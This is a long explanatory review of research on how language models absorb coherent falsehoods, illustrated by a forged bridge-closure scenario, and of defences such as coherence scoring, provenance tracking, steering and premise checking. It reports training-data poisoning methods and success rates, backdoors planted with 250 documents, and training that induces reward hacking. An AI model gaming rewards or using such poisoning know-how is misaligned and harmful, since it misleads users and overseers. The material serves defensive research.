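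Documents about a model can also change how it behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to game its training rewards but contained no demonstrations of it. The models then gamed rewards more or less often, depending on the documents. Developers can also use this effect to improve a model's behavior. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to do this with Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

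The method has side effects that matter for research. Højmark and Scheurer found that one model ended 2 to 10% of its answers in gibberish after training. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their own model kept most of this ability. But in their simulated audits, putting a claim in the special field had no clear advantage over writing the same text in ordinary instructions.

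### Deliberate contamination

Outsiders can't choose an AI company's training documents, but much of the training data comes from the public web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much false text could get into training data through public comments on other people's pages. They inserted text into saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through a public data-cleaning process.

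About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13% of pages could carry planted text into the training data, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in one large open collection. Having a language model clean the text by rewriting it removed nonsense and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, presumably because a coherent claim looks worth preserving.

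Graf and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, regardless of the model's size. That number probably doesn't apply to false beliefs about familiar subjects. Little in the training data conflicts with the planted response to an unusual trigger, but many true statements about Paris conflict with a false one.

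Graf and colleagues measured the effect on opinions by training small models from scratch on data that included a little text favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text was 0.1% of the training data, it raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. A hundredth as much text still raised it by 11 points. Fine-tuning the model as a chat assistant on clean data reduced both effects to less than 3 points. Fine-tuning removed less of the effect in the smallest model, where an increase of 18.6 points fell to 7.4.

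The largest of these models had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models people use. The results also concern mild preferences, which fine-tuning might shift more easily than a detailed false belief. Graf and colleagues expect the danger to be greater in languages with less text online, where the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of the training data.

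## What would ground a model's beliefs

False claims usually reach a model as text, in a prompt or in training data, and the model often has only other text to check them against. To be grounded, a belief needs support from outside the text that makes the claim. That support could come from stored knowledge, testimony by known sources, observation through tools or sensors, or the results of the model's actions.

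One invented case can test all four. Suppose a delivery company uses a model to plan its routes. Someone who wants to disrupt the company sends it three forged documents: an engineer's report of a cracked beam in a bridge, a council notice closing the bridge, and a bus company's email about a diversion. The documents agree on every name and date, but the bridge is sound and open. Most closure notices are genuine, so a person reading the documents would probably believe them too, and it would be reasonable to do so. The case tests whether anything would let the model find out that this notice is false.

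### Clues and crossing answers

In *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence*, Haack (2001) compares evidence to a crossword, where an answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. The clues stand for experience, such as seeing cars on the bridge, and the crossing answers stand for a person's other beliefs. Beliefs can support each other without vicious circularity because the clues come from outside the grid. Unlike a belief about the bridge, seeing it is neither justified nor unjustified.

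Philosophers call this view foundherentism because it combines the foundationalist's reliance on experience with the coherentist's reliance on mutual support among beliefs. As the University of Southampton's *Justification* puts it, a crossword solver can't just "write in any set of words that fit the grid", which is what the forger has done.

Haack judges the quality of evidence by how well it supports the claim, how secure it is independently of the claim, and how much of the relevant evidence it includes. The forged file does well on support, because the crack explains the closure and the closure explains the diversion. It does badly on security, because nothing outside the file backs up the documents. It is also incomplete, because the forger chose its contents. Since a claim can do well in one respect and badly in another, Haack doesn't expect that one of two rival claims will always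 have clearly better evidence.

### Explanatory coherence

Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is more definite about how claims and observations combine. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives seven principles:

1. Symmetry: if one claim coheres with another, the second coheres with the first.
2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any hypotheses that help to explain it. These links weaken as the explanation needs more hypotheses.
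3. Analogy: similar explanations of similar things cohere.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: contradictory claims resist each other.
6. Competition: separate explanations of the same evidence also resist each other, even if both could be true.
7. Acceptability: whether to accept a claim depends on how it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of many relevant observations.

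Data priority still allows observations to be doubted. Thagard justifies it by arguing that people have learned from experience that their observations are usually right, so they should believe them unless they have a substantial reason not to.

Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turn coherence into a scoring problem. The task is to divide a set of claims into accepted and rejected ones. Two claims that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which a division satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two claims that conflict have a negative constraint, which a division satisfies by accepting exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the best division has the highest total

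$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied constraints}} w_{ij}$$

Suppose the delivery company's model has the file's three claims (crack, closure and diversion) and one observation, that a camera shows cars crossing the bridge. The crack and the closure support each other with weight 2, as do the closure and the diversion. The closure conflicts with the observation with weight 4.

Accepting the file and rejecting the cars satisfies every constraint, for a score of 8. Accepting the cars and rejecting the file also scores 8, because swapping the accepted and rejected claims never changes the score. Constraints among the claims therefore can't by themselves favour the true story over the false one.

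Thagard's program, ECHO, solves this with an evidence element that it always accepts. A claim with support of its own gets a positive link to this element. A careless reader might give each of the four claims a link of weight 1 just because it appears in the text, while a better reader might give the camera's link a weight of 5.

| Claims accepted | No links to the evidence element | Every claim linked with weight 1 | Camera's weight raised to 5 |
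|---|---|---|---|
| The file's three claims | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Only the cars on the bridge | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| All four | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The false story is accepted when the camera's observation counts as just another sentence, and rejected when the observation has enough weight of its own. In each case, no other way of dividing the sentences into accepted and rejected is more coherent.

The camera needs a weight above 3 to outweigh the file, because each of the file's three claims adds 1. A longer forgery would score higher, which repeats the mistake of counting one author's claims as separate evidence. If the three claims shared a single point, the camera would only need a weight above 1.

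The order in which a program reads the claims can also matter. A program that decides on each claim once, taking the file first and the camera last, would accept all four claims even with the camera at 5, including that the bridge is closed and that cars are crossing it. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that people with limited attention and memory may sometimes reason this way. Checking every way of dividing the claims would avoid the problem, but 100 claims can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways, so practical programs use approximations.

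The first column of scores is what Thagard and Verbeurgt call a pure coherence problem, in which no claim gets priority. The last column is a discriminating coherence problem, in which the observation gets priority but can still be rejected. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that pure coherence gives little reason to expect truth, and they rely on observation to connect beliefs to the world. Thagard later argued in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2006) that coherence leads at least roughly to truth when the explanations describe mechanisms. That may well hold for science over a long period, but it wouldn't expose the forger, who has supplied a good mechanism.

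### Coherence graphs built by models

Researchers have usually specified the claims and constraints by hand. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could do this instead. They generated 76 graphs of 5 to 23 claims, turned them into sentences such as "the living room is hot", and asked nine models which pairs were consistent, inconsistent or unrelated.

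On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 when about a fifth of the pairs were related and 0.69 when about three quarters were. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the sentences were easier than real documents, because Huntsman and Thomas made every relation obvious. To link a cracked beam to a bus diversion in a real document, a model needs to know something about bridges and buses.

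Even a perfect graph wouldn't be enough to ground a model's beliefs, as the paper's introductory example shows. It contains nine claims about Dutch cities. The capital is Amsterdam, but every highest-scoring division of the claims accepts that it is The Hague, because parliament is there and the prime minister lives there.

Huntsman and Thomas suggest anchoring such a system by hard-coding propositions that people have conclusively established. Hard-coding "Amsterdam is the capital" as accepted would correct the Dutch example, but this approach wouldn't help with the bridge, because nobody has conclusively established whether it is open this morning. Someone also has to choose the hard-coded propositions, and the system would have no way to fix a mistake among them.

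### Whether text can ground a model

Stored knowledge is the obvious source of fixed points for a model's beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether a system trained only on text has any connection to the world. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes two thought experiments that support opposite answers.

In the first thought experiment, by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two people stranded on separate islands write to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable, learns to predict the messages, and starts impersonating one of the people. Bender and Koller conclude that its replies have no connection to the things the two people are discussing.

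Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a text screen. They argue that his words can still refer to real things, because what a word refers to depends on how other people have used it. Ordinary testimony works similarly. Someone who has only read about ancient Rome can still have beliefs about it, and good reasons for them, because the text reflects what other people saw and checked.

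Some experimental evidence supports the idea that text can carry such traces. Reynolds cites a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed. But Othello is close to the best possible case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while nothing in a model's training text determines the present state of a bridge.

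Reynolds adds that text carries useful traces only if its writers corrected their claims against the facts. Propaganda leaves patterns in a model as durable as those left by scientific literature, but its writers adjusted it to what audiences would accept.

Izzy's side seems to have the stronger argument about reference, and that argument probably extends to grounding for well-documented facts. When o4-mini answered "Becerra" from memory, its answer had a real but indirect connection to what Biden did. Training on false documents can damage that connection, but this doesn't show that it never existed.

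However, the model can't detect the forged file from stored knowledge alone. It may know that the bridge exists, that beams crack, and that councils close damaged bridges, which makes the file more believable. As Reynolds points out, information that doesn't reach a system can't correct the information that does. The octopus and Izzy have the same problem, whatever their words refer to.

### Testimony from known sources

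Much of a model's stored knowledge comes from claims people made, without a record of who made them. Reynolds expects training to preserve the general patterns of a subject better than particular records and their sources. That would explain how a model can discuss a field competently but invent quotations and author lists.

Knowing the source of a claim makes further checks possible. The delivery company could ring the council, using a number found outside the file, and ask who inspected the bridge. Haack's account of how scientists rely on one another explains why this helps. They need grounds for confidence in an observer's competence, instruments and honesty, and she thinks they can reasonably be more suspicious when the reported result is extraordinary. One of her examples is a claim that an extremely dilute solution of bee venom still affects blood cells. Apparently a single person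 had made all the supporting observations, so even a hundred papers citing them would still have depended on that one observer.

The forged file isn't based on any observation, because nobody inspected the bridge. A complete record of where each document came from would reveal this, but a forger can fake records too. Genuine sources can also be wrong. If the forger had sent the engineer's report to the council first, an honest official might have recorded the bridge as closed, and would then confirm the closure to anyone who called.

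### Observation and forged observations

With a camera, the model doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of the bridge, but the images don't have quite the same status as clues in Haack's crossword. They reach the model as data that someone could have altered, so it makes sense to ask whether the model should trust them. The model can also misread an unaltered image. Reynolds mentions research showing that image models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture.

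Even an accurate reading can mislead if it comes from the wrong source. A camera pointed at the next bridge along, for example, would mislead the delivery company. Haack describes a meteorite from Mars in which scientists reported possible signs of ancient life in 1996. Two years later, chemical studies found that significant amounts of its organic material had come from the Antarctic ice around it, though they didn't examine the molecules most important to the claim.

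Forgery is harder to deal with, because data priority can help the forger. Suppose the forger adds a fake camera log showing barriers across the bridge, and the program gives it a weight of 5, the same as the real camera. The fake log supports the closure with weight 2 and conflicts with the real camera with weight 4. Accepting the enlarged file scores 22 and accepting only the real camera scores 19, so the false story wins again.

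The weight of an observation should depend on how it reached the model. An image that the model requests directly from the council's camera should carry more weight than a sentence in the file describing an image, because someone would have to control the camera or the connection to fake it. Thagard's defence of data priority supports this, since people have learned to trust particular kinds of observation, not every claim labelled an observation.

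More observations won't help a model that explains them away, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took the real internet for a simulation.

### The results of actions

Actions can test beliefs. If the company sends a van to the bridge and the van crosses, the bridge isn't closed. But a model that believed the file's claim that the bridge was closed would send the van another way. The delivery would count as a success, and the model would keep its false belief because the van never went to the bridge.

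In one experiment in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a model chose settings to make computer programs run faster and explained why they should work. Its choices improved performance 72% of the time, but its explanations matched the measured changes only 41% of the time. In one run, it tried to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program sped up by about 1%, but the failure rate stayed at 22%.

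In the second task, the model adjusted the training of a neural network and could directly observe how training was going. Its explanations matched the measurements 90% of the time, but only 60% of its changes helped. It once correctly attributed unstable results to a change of training method, then chose a remedy that left the network's error 52% higher.

The paper describes this as coherence occurring without grounding and grounding without coherence, but it measured a gap between grounding and success. It assumed the explanations were coherent because the format required the model to set out a chain of reasoning. It also compared only two tasks, which differed in more than how much the model could observe. Still, the results are good evidence that a successful action doesn't confirm the explanation behind it.

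The paper requires a justified belief to guide action, so it also finds Haack's crossword analogy incomplete, because a solver might fill in the right word and be unable to use it in a sentence. This requirement seems right for understanding but too demanding for justified belief, since a doctor can have excellent grounds for diagnosing a disease that nobody can treat.

Testing by action can also be dangerous. If the company sends a van across because it suspects the engineer's report is forged, and the report is real, the van will be on a bridge with a cracked beam. Even a safe crossing would show only that the bridge was open, and the report could still be true.

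### Correction

Reynolds argues that a link to the facts is not enough, because a system can have one and still be unable to notice or repair a new mistake. He distinguishes between constraint inherited from training and a route by which today's facts can change today's answer. For a model to have what he calls corrective control, five conditions must hold along a single connected path. Applied to the bridge, the conditions are as follows.

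| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Changes at the bridge reach the system | The camera is showing last week's footage |
| Detection | The system can register a mismatch | Nothing compares the image with the file |
| Independence | The check doesn't repeat the original error | A second model reads the same file and agrees with it |
| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to act on | An alert reports a problem with the route but not which claim is wrong |
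| Uptake | The correction improves the answer in time | The alert arrives, and the planning software ignores it |

The models that acted on payment notices they had rated untrustworthy failed on uptake, and better sensors wouldn't have helped them.

A search tool can fail to give a model access to the relevant facts without anyone noticing, because the model still appears to have consulted a source. An out-of-date index may return last year's notice about the bridge, or the system may retrieve only half a document, or a passage that matches the question's wording but is about something else.

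Feedback from people doesn't necessarily help either. If a manager approves the new route after reading the forged file, the approval reflects the manager's opinion and adds no evidence about the bridge. Rewards based on running code or checking proofs are better because the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they work only for what the check covers, and only while it runs. Reynolds points out that a model trained against an arithmetic checker still can't determine whether today's figure is right.

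Reynolds argues for his account and draws predictions from it, but he hasn't yet tested it on real systems. For medical questions, he expects searching guidelines to help with those the guidelines answer, and a measuring instrument to help with those about a particular patient's condition. He admits that the same prediction follows from a simpler theory, that models do better when they have more relevant information. To try to separate the two theories, he proposes comparing two checkers matched for accuracy and information, only one of which tends to repeat the main model's mistakes. If the checkers were equally useful, that would count against his view.

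Even a correction that works may not last. If a driver tells the model that the bridge is open, the model can change its answer, but only for the rest of that conversation. Unless the company stores the correction where the model will read it, the next person to upload the file will get the original wrong answer.

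## Methods for resisting coherent falsehoods, and their costs

A delivery company could protect its route-planning model from forged bridge closures by telling it to ignore every closure notice. The model would then also send vans to bridges that really are closed. Most methods for resisting false text similarly make a model disregard some true text, and an experiment that uses only false text can't detect this.

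### Scoring both kinds of error

Suppose researchers give several versions of a model 100 true reports and 100 false ones, all of which contradict its stored knowledge.

| Version of the model | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Ignores everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Original | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| With a warning about misinformation | 50 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 |
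| With good checks on sources | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

The warning and the checks both cut the number of false reports the model accepts from 50 to 16, but the warning also makes it accept 34 fewer true reports, while the checks don't reduce that number. A test with only false reports would not show this difference, and ignoring every report would score higher on it than either method.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how willing they are to say yes. Let *H* be the proportion of true reports the model accepts and *F* the proportion of false ones. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion *p* of the area below it. Then

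$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means a stronger tendency to reject. The warning raised only *c*. *GeoContext* (2026) uses these measures to evaluate models that check claims about where a photograph was taken, because a model that rejected every claim would be right about every false location without being able to recognise a true one.

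In practice, resistance to falsehoods and openness to correction seem to conflict. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.7% of valid corrections to its answers on hard exam questions, while the more capable GPT-4o accepted only 85.3%. Llama's higher rate doesn't make it the better model, because a model that gave in to everybody would also accept nearly every valid correction.

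*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a fairer design. Each question appears in four versions: alone, with a misleading note, with a correct note written in the same style and with similar confidence, and with an irrelevant note of similar length. A model can't do well on all four by always trusting the notes or always ignoring them.

### Asking for scepticism

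Telling a model to be careful takes almost no effort and adds no information about the claim, but it can greatly reduce how often the model follows false text. In Jeripity Venkata's comparison of instructions, GPT-5.5 almost stopped following false sentences when told to use its own knowledge. But the comparison included no true sentences, so it didn't measure how much true news GPT-5.5 would have rejected under the same instruction.

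Kanaan and colleagues tested warnings and examples of misinformation on three models, measuring discrimination and bias separately. They used AUROC for discrimination, which started between 0.67 and 0.76 (guessing gives 0.5).

Most of the interventions mainly changed the model's bias. On Llama-3.1-8B, even unrelated messages raised *c* by about 0.3, much as some of the misinformation examples did, and AUROC moved by less than 0.005. In the table above, a shift of 0.3 would take the original model from accepting 84 true and 50 false reports to accepting about 76 and 38. On Gemma-2-27B, one set of machine-generated examples made the model more suspicious, so it rated false items as less credible, but it also became worse at telling true from false, and AUROC fell by 0.072.

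Asking the model to be sceptical, without giving examples, raised AUROC by 0.094 on GPT-OSS-20B, and a warning alone raised it by 0.061 on Gemma.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents in a debate had read a false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted. With a true passage or none, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically clear. This is encouraging, but if the agents could already answer most questions unaided, ignoring a true passage would have reduced their accuracy very little. A harder test would use news that the models can't already know.

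Asking a model to assess its documents first may not help much either. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its documents before GPT-OSS-20B rewrote its answers. The rating step raised the score on a test of common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Steering towards memory or context

Researchers with access to a model's weights can change how strongly it relies on the text in its context. They usually target its attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing.

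*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that an attention head's effect can depend on the form of the false text. In Gemma-2B, switching off certain heads made the context's answer more likely when the false text was one sentence, but for two of the four heads with the largest effect, switching them off made that answer less likely when the text was a coherent paragraph. Changes that helped separately could interfere with each other. Adjusting the three best heads raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but adjusting the ten best raised it only to 0.14.

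Their method, JuICE, deals with this in two steps:

1. It scores each head on four examples by how much scaling the head's output raises the probability of the wanted answer. It discards any head that does harm with no false text, with a false sentence or with a false paragraph, and keeps the few best.
2. It runs the model twice on each question. The first run records what the chosen heads produce, and the second adds scaled copies of those recordings back in. Because the recordings come from an undisturbed run, a change to one head can't distort what the method adds at another.

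The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact, such as capitals and the authors of books.

| Model | Text before the question | Unaltered | Told to use its memory | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | None | 78.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| Gemma-2B | False sentence | 11.3% | 29.6% | 75.3% |
| Gemma-2B | Coherent false paragraph | 0.2% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
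| Llama-2-7B | False sentence | 25.9% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | Coherent false paragraph | 0.2% | 19.8% | 83.0% |

These results show that the models still had the right answers available after reading coherent paragraphs that contradicted them. But JuICE is just as effective at making a model follow its context. On five other datasets, where the researchers counted the context's answer as correct, it raised Llama-2-7B's average from 34.9% to 66.6%.

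So someone has to decide beforehand whether to trust the context, and JuICE doesn't help with that decision. A model steered towards memory would presumably reject a true report of a new football champion as firmly as a false one. The models tested were also small and are now old, and users of a commercial chatbot can't access its attention heads.

### Grouping records by origin

Showing a model only the earliest report in each chain of copies works well against reprints, but it discards anything a later article adds. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes a program that keeps the additions. The program takes the documents and a list of which ones share an origin. It deletes repeated passages within each group, joins the rest and gives the model one record per group.

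If *A*_G is the set of distinct passages in group *G*, and *a* is a function that limits how much any one group can contribute, the total evidence is

$$E = \sum_{G} a(A_G)$$

Another copy of a passage leaves *A*_G unchanged, so it adds nothing. A new passage from the same origin can change that group's term but can't add another term.

This guarantee covers what enters the model, but the model may still weigh the records badly. Liu and colleagues took 160 words supporting one side of a question and changed only how they divided the words into records. Across four small models, splitting one source's text into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. Both kinds of grouping error can therefore distort the model's answers, and wrongly merging sources suppresses honest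 agreement between them.

Part of that effect came from the headings added with each extra record. When the researchers kept the headings and total length identical, the effect still had the expected direction in all 16 comparisons but shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points.

The results were less consistent for invented marketing campaigns, in which four texts in different genres restated one brief. Dividing the campaign into four records raised support for the product by 27 points in Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-8B, separating four independent reports raised support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the other. Correct grouping can't make a model weigh evidence sensibly when order affects it this strongly.

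The program also depends on someone knowing which texts belong to which group. Standard tests for exact and near copies missed every link between the campaign texts. A program that compares sentence meanings found the links, but the texts followed deliberately regular templates, which made this easier. Liu and colleagues also prove that text alone isn't always enough to identify the groups. If the same four articles could have come from either one author or four, a program that reads only the articles must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one. Ownership records or publication logs could show which case is true, but they have to come from outside the prompt.

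*CrEst* (2025) avoids that requirement by estimating each document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the other documents. This could expose a single odd document among honest ones. It would probably rate the documents in the forged bridge file as credible, since they agree with each other because one person wrote them.

### Recording where each claim came from

A citation identifies the document a claim came from, but several programs may have altered the claim since. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) attaches to each claim a record of every step in its history, such as the textbook it came from, the program that extracted the text, and the model that wrote it up. Raja took the design from the study of hadith (reports about the words and deeds of the Prophet Muhammad), in which scholars graded each person who had passed on a report.

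Raja's system gives each step a grade for each subject, because a model that is reliable on dates may be unreliable on equations. A chain normally gets the grade of its weakest step, though an independent chain carrying the same claim can raise that grade. The system also checks separately for contradictions with other stored claims. The two results determine whether it serves the claim, sends it to a person or quarantines it.

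A person has to judge whether an apparent contradiction is real. An earlier prototype flagged 19 in physics textbooks, and in every case both statements were right in their own setting. For example, momentum is *mv* for an ordinary moving object and *h*/*λ* for a photon.

To test the grading, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and simulated four processing programs that corrupted 1%, 2%, 15% and 18% of the claims they handled, by flipping signs or swapping digits. The system used audits to grade the first three programs roughly correctly. The worst program appeared too rarely in the audited data to be graded.

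The system quarantined 29% of the 14,001 test claims because the program with the 15% fault rate had handled them. Most of those claims must have been sound, because even if the worst program had also handled all of them, only about 30% of them would have contained a fault.

The system could serve no more than 4.8% of the claims in the main comparison, because its contradiction check was inconclusive on most real prose. None of the claims it served was corrupt. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 100 corrupt claims, so serving fewer claims doesn't fully explain the result. But the experiment also included a simulated human reviewer who never made a mistake, which may explain part of it. Raja draws no conclusion about how the system would compare with others that serve as many claims.

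### Teaching models to use reliability labels

Some fact-checking systems attach a label such as "high trust" or "low trust" to each source. The labels add outside information, but a model has to learn how to use them. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that the evidence should determine the verdict, while the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks to search further.

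They tested this by swapping the high and low labels without changing the wording of the evidence. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, and so did requests for more searching. But the swap also changed 4 to 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and up to half of those from Veri-R1, a model other researchers had trained to verify claims.

Some of these changes seem reasonable. A less reliable report is weaker evidence, so a model might rightly move from "supported" to "not enough information", and most of the changes were of this kind. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is much harder to defend when all the high labels have dropped together, because trusting a report less doesn't make it evidence for the opposite.

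Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts regardless of trust, made the 8-billion-parameter model more dependent on trust labels. The rate of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy barely changed. The training data probably contributed. Every claim in it with a low-trust source was false, so a model could earn rewards by treating the label as the answer.

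Su and colleagues then trained on each claim twice, with the original and the exchanged labels, and rewarded the same verdict both times.

| Model | Verdicts changed, ordinary training | Verdicts changed, training with exchanged labels | Accuracy, before and after the exchange was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.9% | 7.8% | 61.7%, 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 14.7% | 65.1%, 64.2% |

The small model improved slightly and kept adjusting its confidence to the labels, so it hadn't just learned to ignore them. The larger model showed no detectable improvement. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" didn't become rarer in either model. The runs used only 311 claims and 25 training steps, so longer training on better-balanced data might do more.

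Models do not always follow the sources they say they trust, so their behavior needs to be tested directly. Schuster and colleagues compared the kinds of source models said they preferred with the kinds they followed when two tables disagreed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was clearly the opposite of the observed one.

### Checking premises before answering

A premise-checking system works on the user's question instead of the documents. It lists the question's premises and checks them as separate steps before answering.

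In August 2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* reported that such systems made ordinary question answering worse. The researchers compared them with simply answering, on four sets of questions. Each reply received a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant clearly correcting a false premise or leaving a true one alone. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, they judged that about 13% had a false premise, so they calculated expected performance as

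$$V = 0.13\,V_{\text{false}} + 0.87\,V_{\text{true}}$$

Simply answering the question scored best on this measure, although it rarely corrected false premises. Asking the model directly whether a question contained a false premise was among the best methods for catching false premises, but it scored worst overall.

To find the weak step, the researchers supplied the correct list of premises and tested only the checking.

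| Checker | Premises about | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, no documents | Cancer | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | Cancer | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Cancer | 96% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | Simple facts from a database | 92% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Simple facts from a database | 94% | 76% |

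OLMo's perfect score on false premises means little, because a checker that rejected every premise would get the same score. Gemini distinguished true premises from false ones to some extent, especially on simple facts, but it tended to reject whatever it couldn't confirm. Letting it reason first made this worse for the cancer premises. Without documents, its acceptance of true cancer premises fell from 33% to 22%.

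The cost is larger because false premises are rare. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one premise, and 130 of those premises are false. If Gemini with web search were as accurate on them as it was on the cancer premises, it would reject about 125 false premises and 600 true ones, so 83% of its objections would be mistaken. At its accuracy on the simple facts, 63% would be mistaken. People asking about cancer may well hold more false beliefs than the average user, in which case more of the objections would be correct.

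The formula for *V* also gives equal weight to unnecessary corrections and missed ones. In medicine, catching a dangerous assumption might justify some unnecessary corrections. But a user who has seen five wrong corrections for every right one will probably stop reading them.

### Searching when the search results are false

Searching can supply facts that neither the prompt nor the model contains. This makes it the obvious remedy for a checker that rejects what it can't confirm, but searching also adds any false text it finds.

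In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured this danger with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The people and events were fictional, so models couldn't answer from stored knowledge, and the researchers removed any question GPT-5 could often guess without searching. Several independent articles supported each true answer. The models could search and read almost without limit.

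In one condition, the researchers put a single plausible false article at the top of the first page of search results.

| Who answered | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with the false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.5 times per question with ordinary results and 6.6 times with the false article, so the conflict prompted almost no extra searching. The models also stayed highly confident. More searching did not always help. GPT-5 once made 162 calls to put a series of regulations in order and still got the order wrong.

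The human scores come from a small sample in one world, but they show that the evidence was good enough to find the truth. Shah and Ozgur didn't test the false article further down the list, so they can't tell how much of the damage came from its position. All four models are well behind current ones, which may do considerably better. Invented worlds are also close to the worst case, because on familiar subjects a model can compare the article with what it learned in training.

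Adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve this if the checker has no new information. In the debates about false passages, a checker that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed 2 to 25% of the final answers without making them more accurate overall. Where the claim allows it, running a calculation or a program is a better check, provided the model runs it itself. Models often accept a wrong answer just because a message attributes it to a tool.

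### Finding fragile beliefs in advance

Checking everything takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which of a model's beliefs are most likely to be overturned. Confidence is only a partial guide. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but if it also rates it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is probably more fragile.

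Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a number. Let *X* be all the other statements in a collection that the model doesn't disbelieve, and let *t* be the probability above which it counts as believing something. The stability of a belief *P* is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X}$$

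If the probability of *P* stays above the threshold given each of 176 out of 200 other statements, its stability is 0.88. The researchers estimated these probabilities by training probes to classify statements as true, false or neither from the model's activations. They then applied similar probes to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*".

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile across models, which suggests that the measure isn't just noise, though the shared questions and method could produce some of that agreement.

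To see whether stability predicted behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, then had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11 of them. In one other combination, the more stable beliefs clearly moved more. The typical difference was small, at 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. The user merely disagreed, so the results don't establish that stability predicts how a model will respond to a coherent false document.

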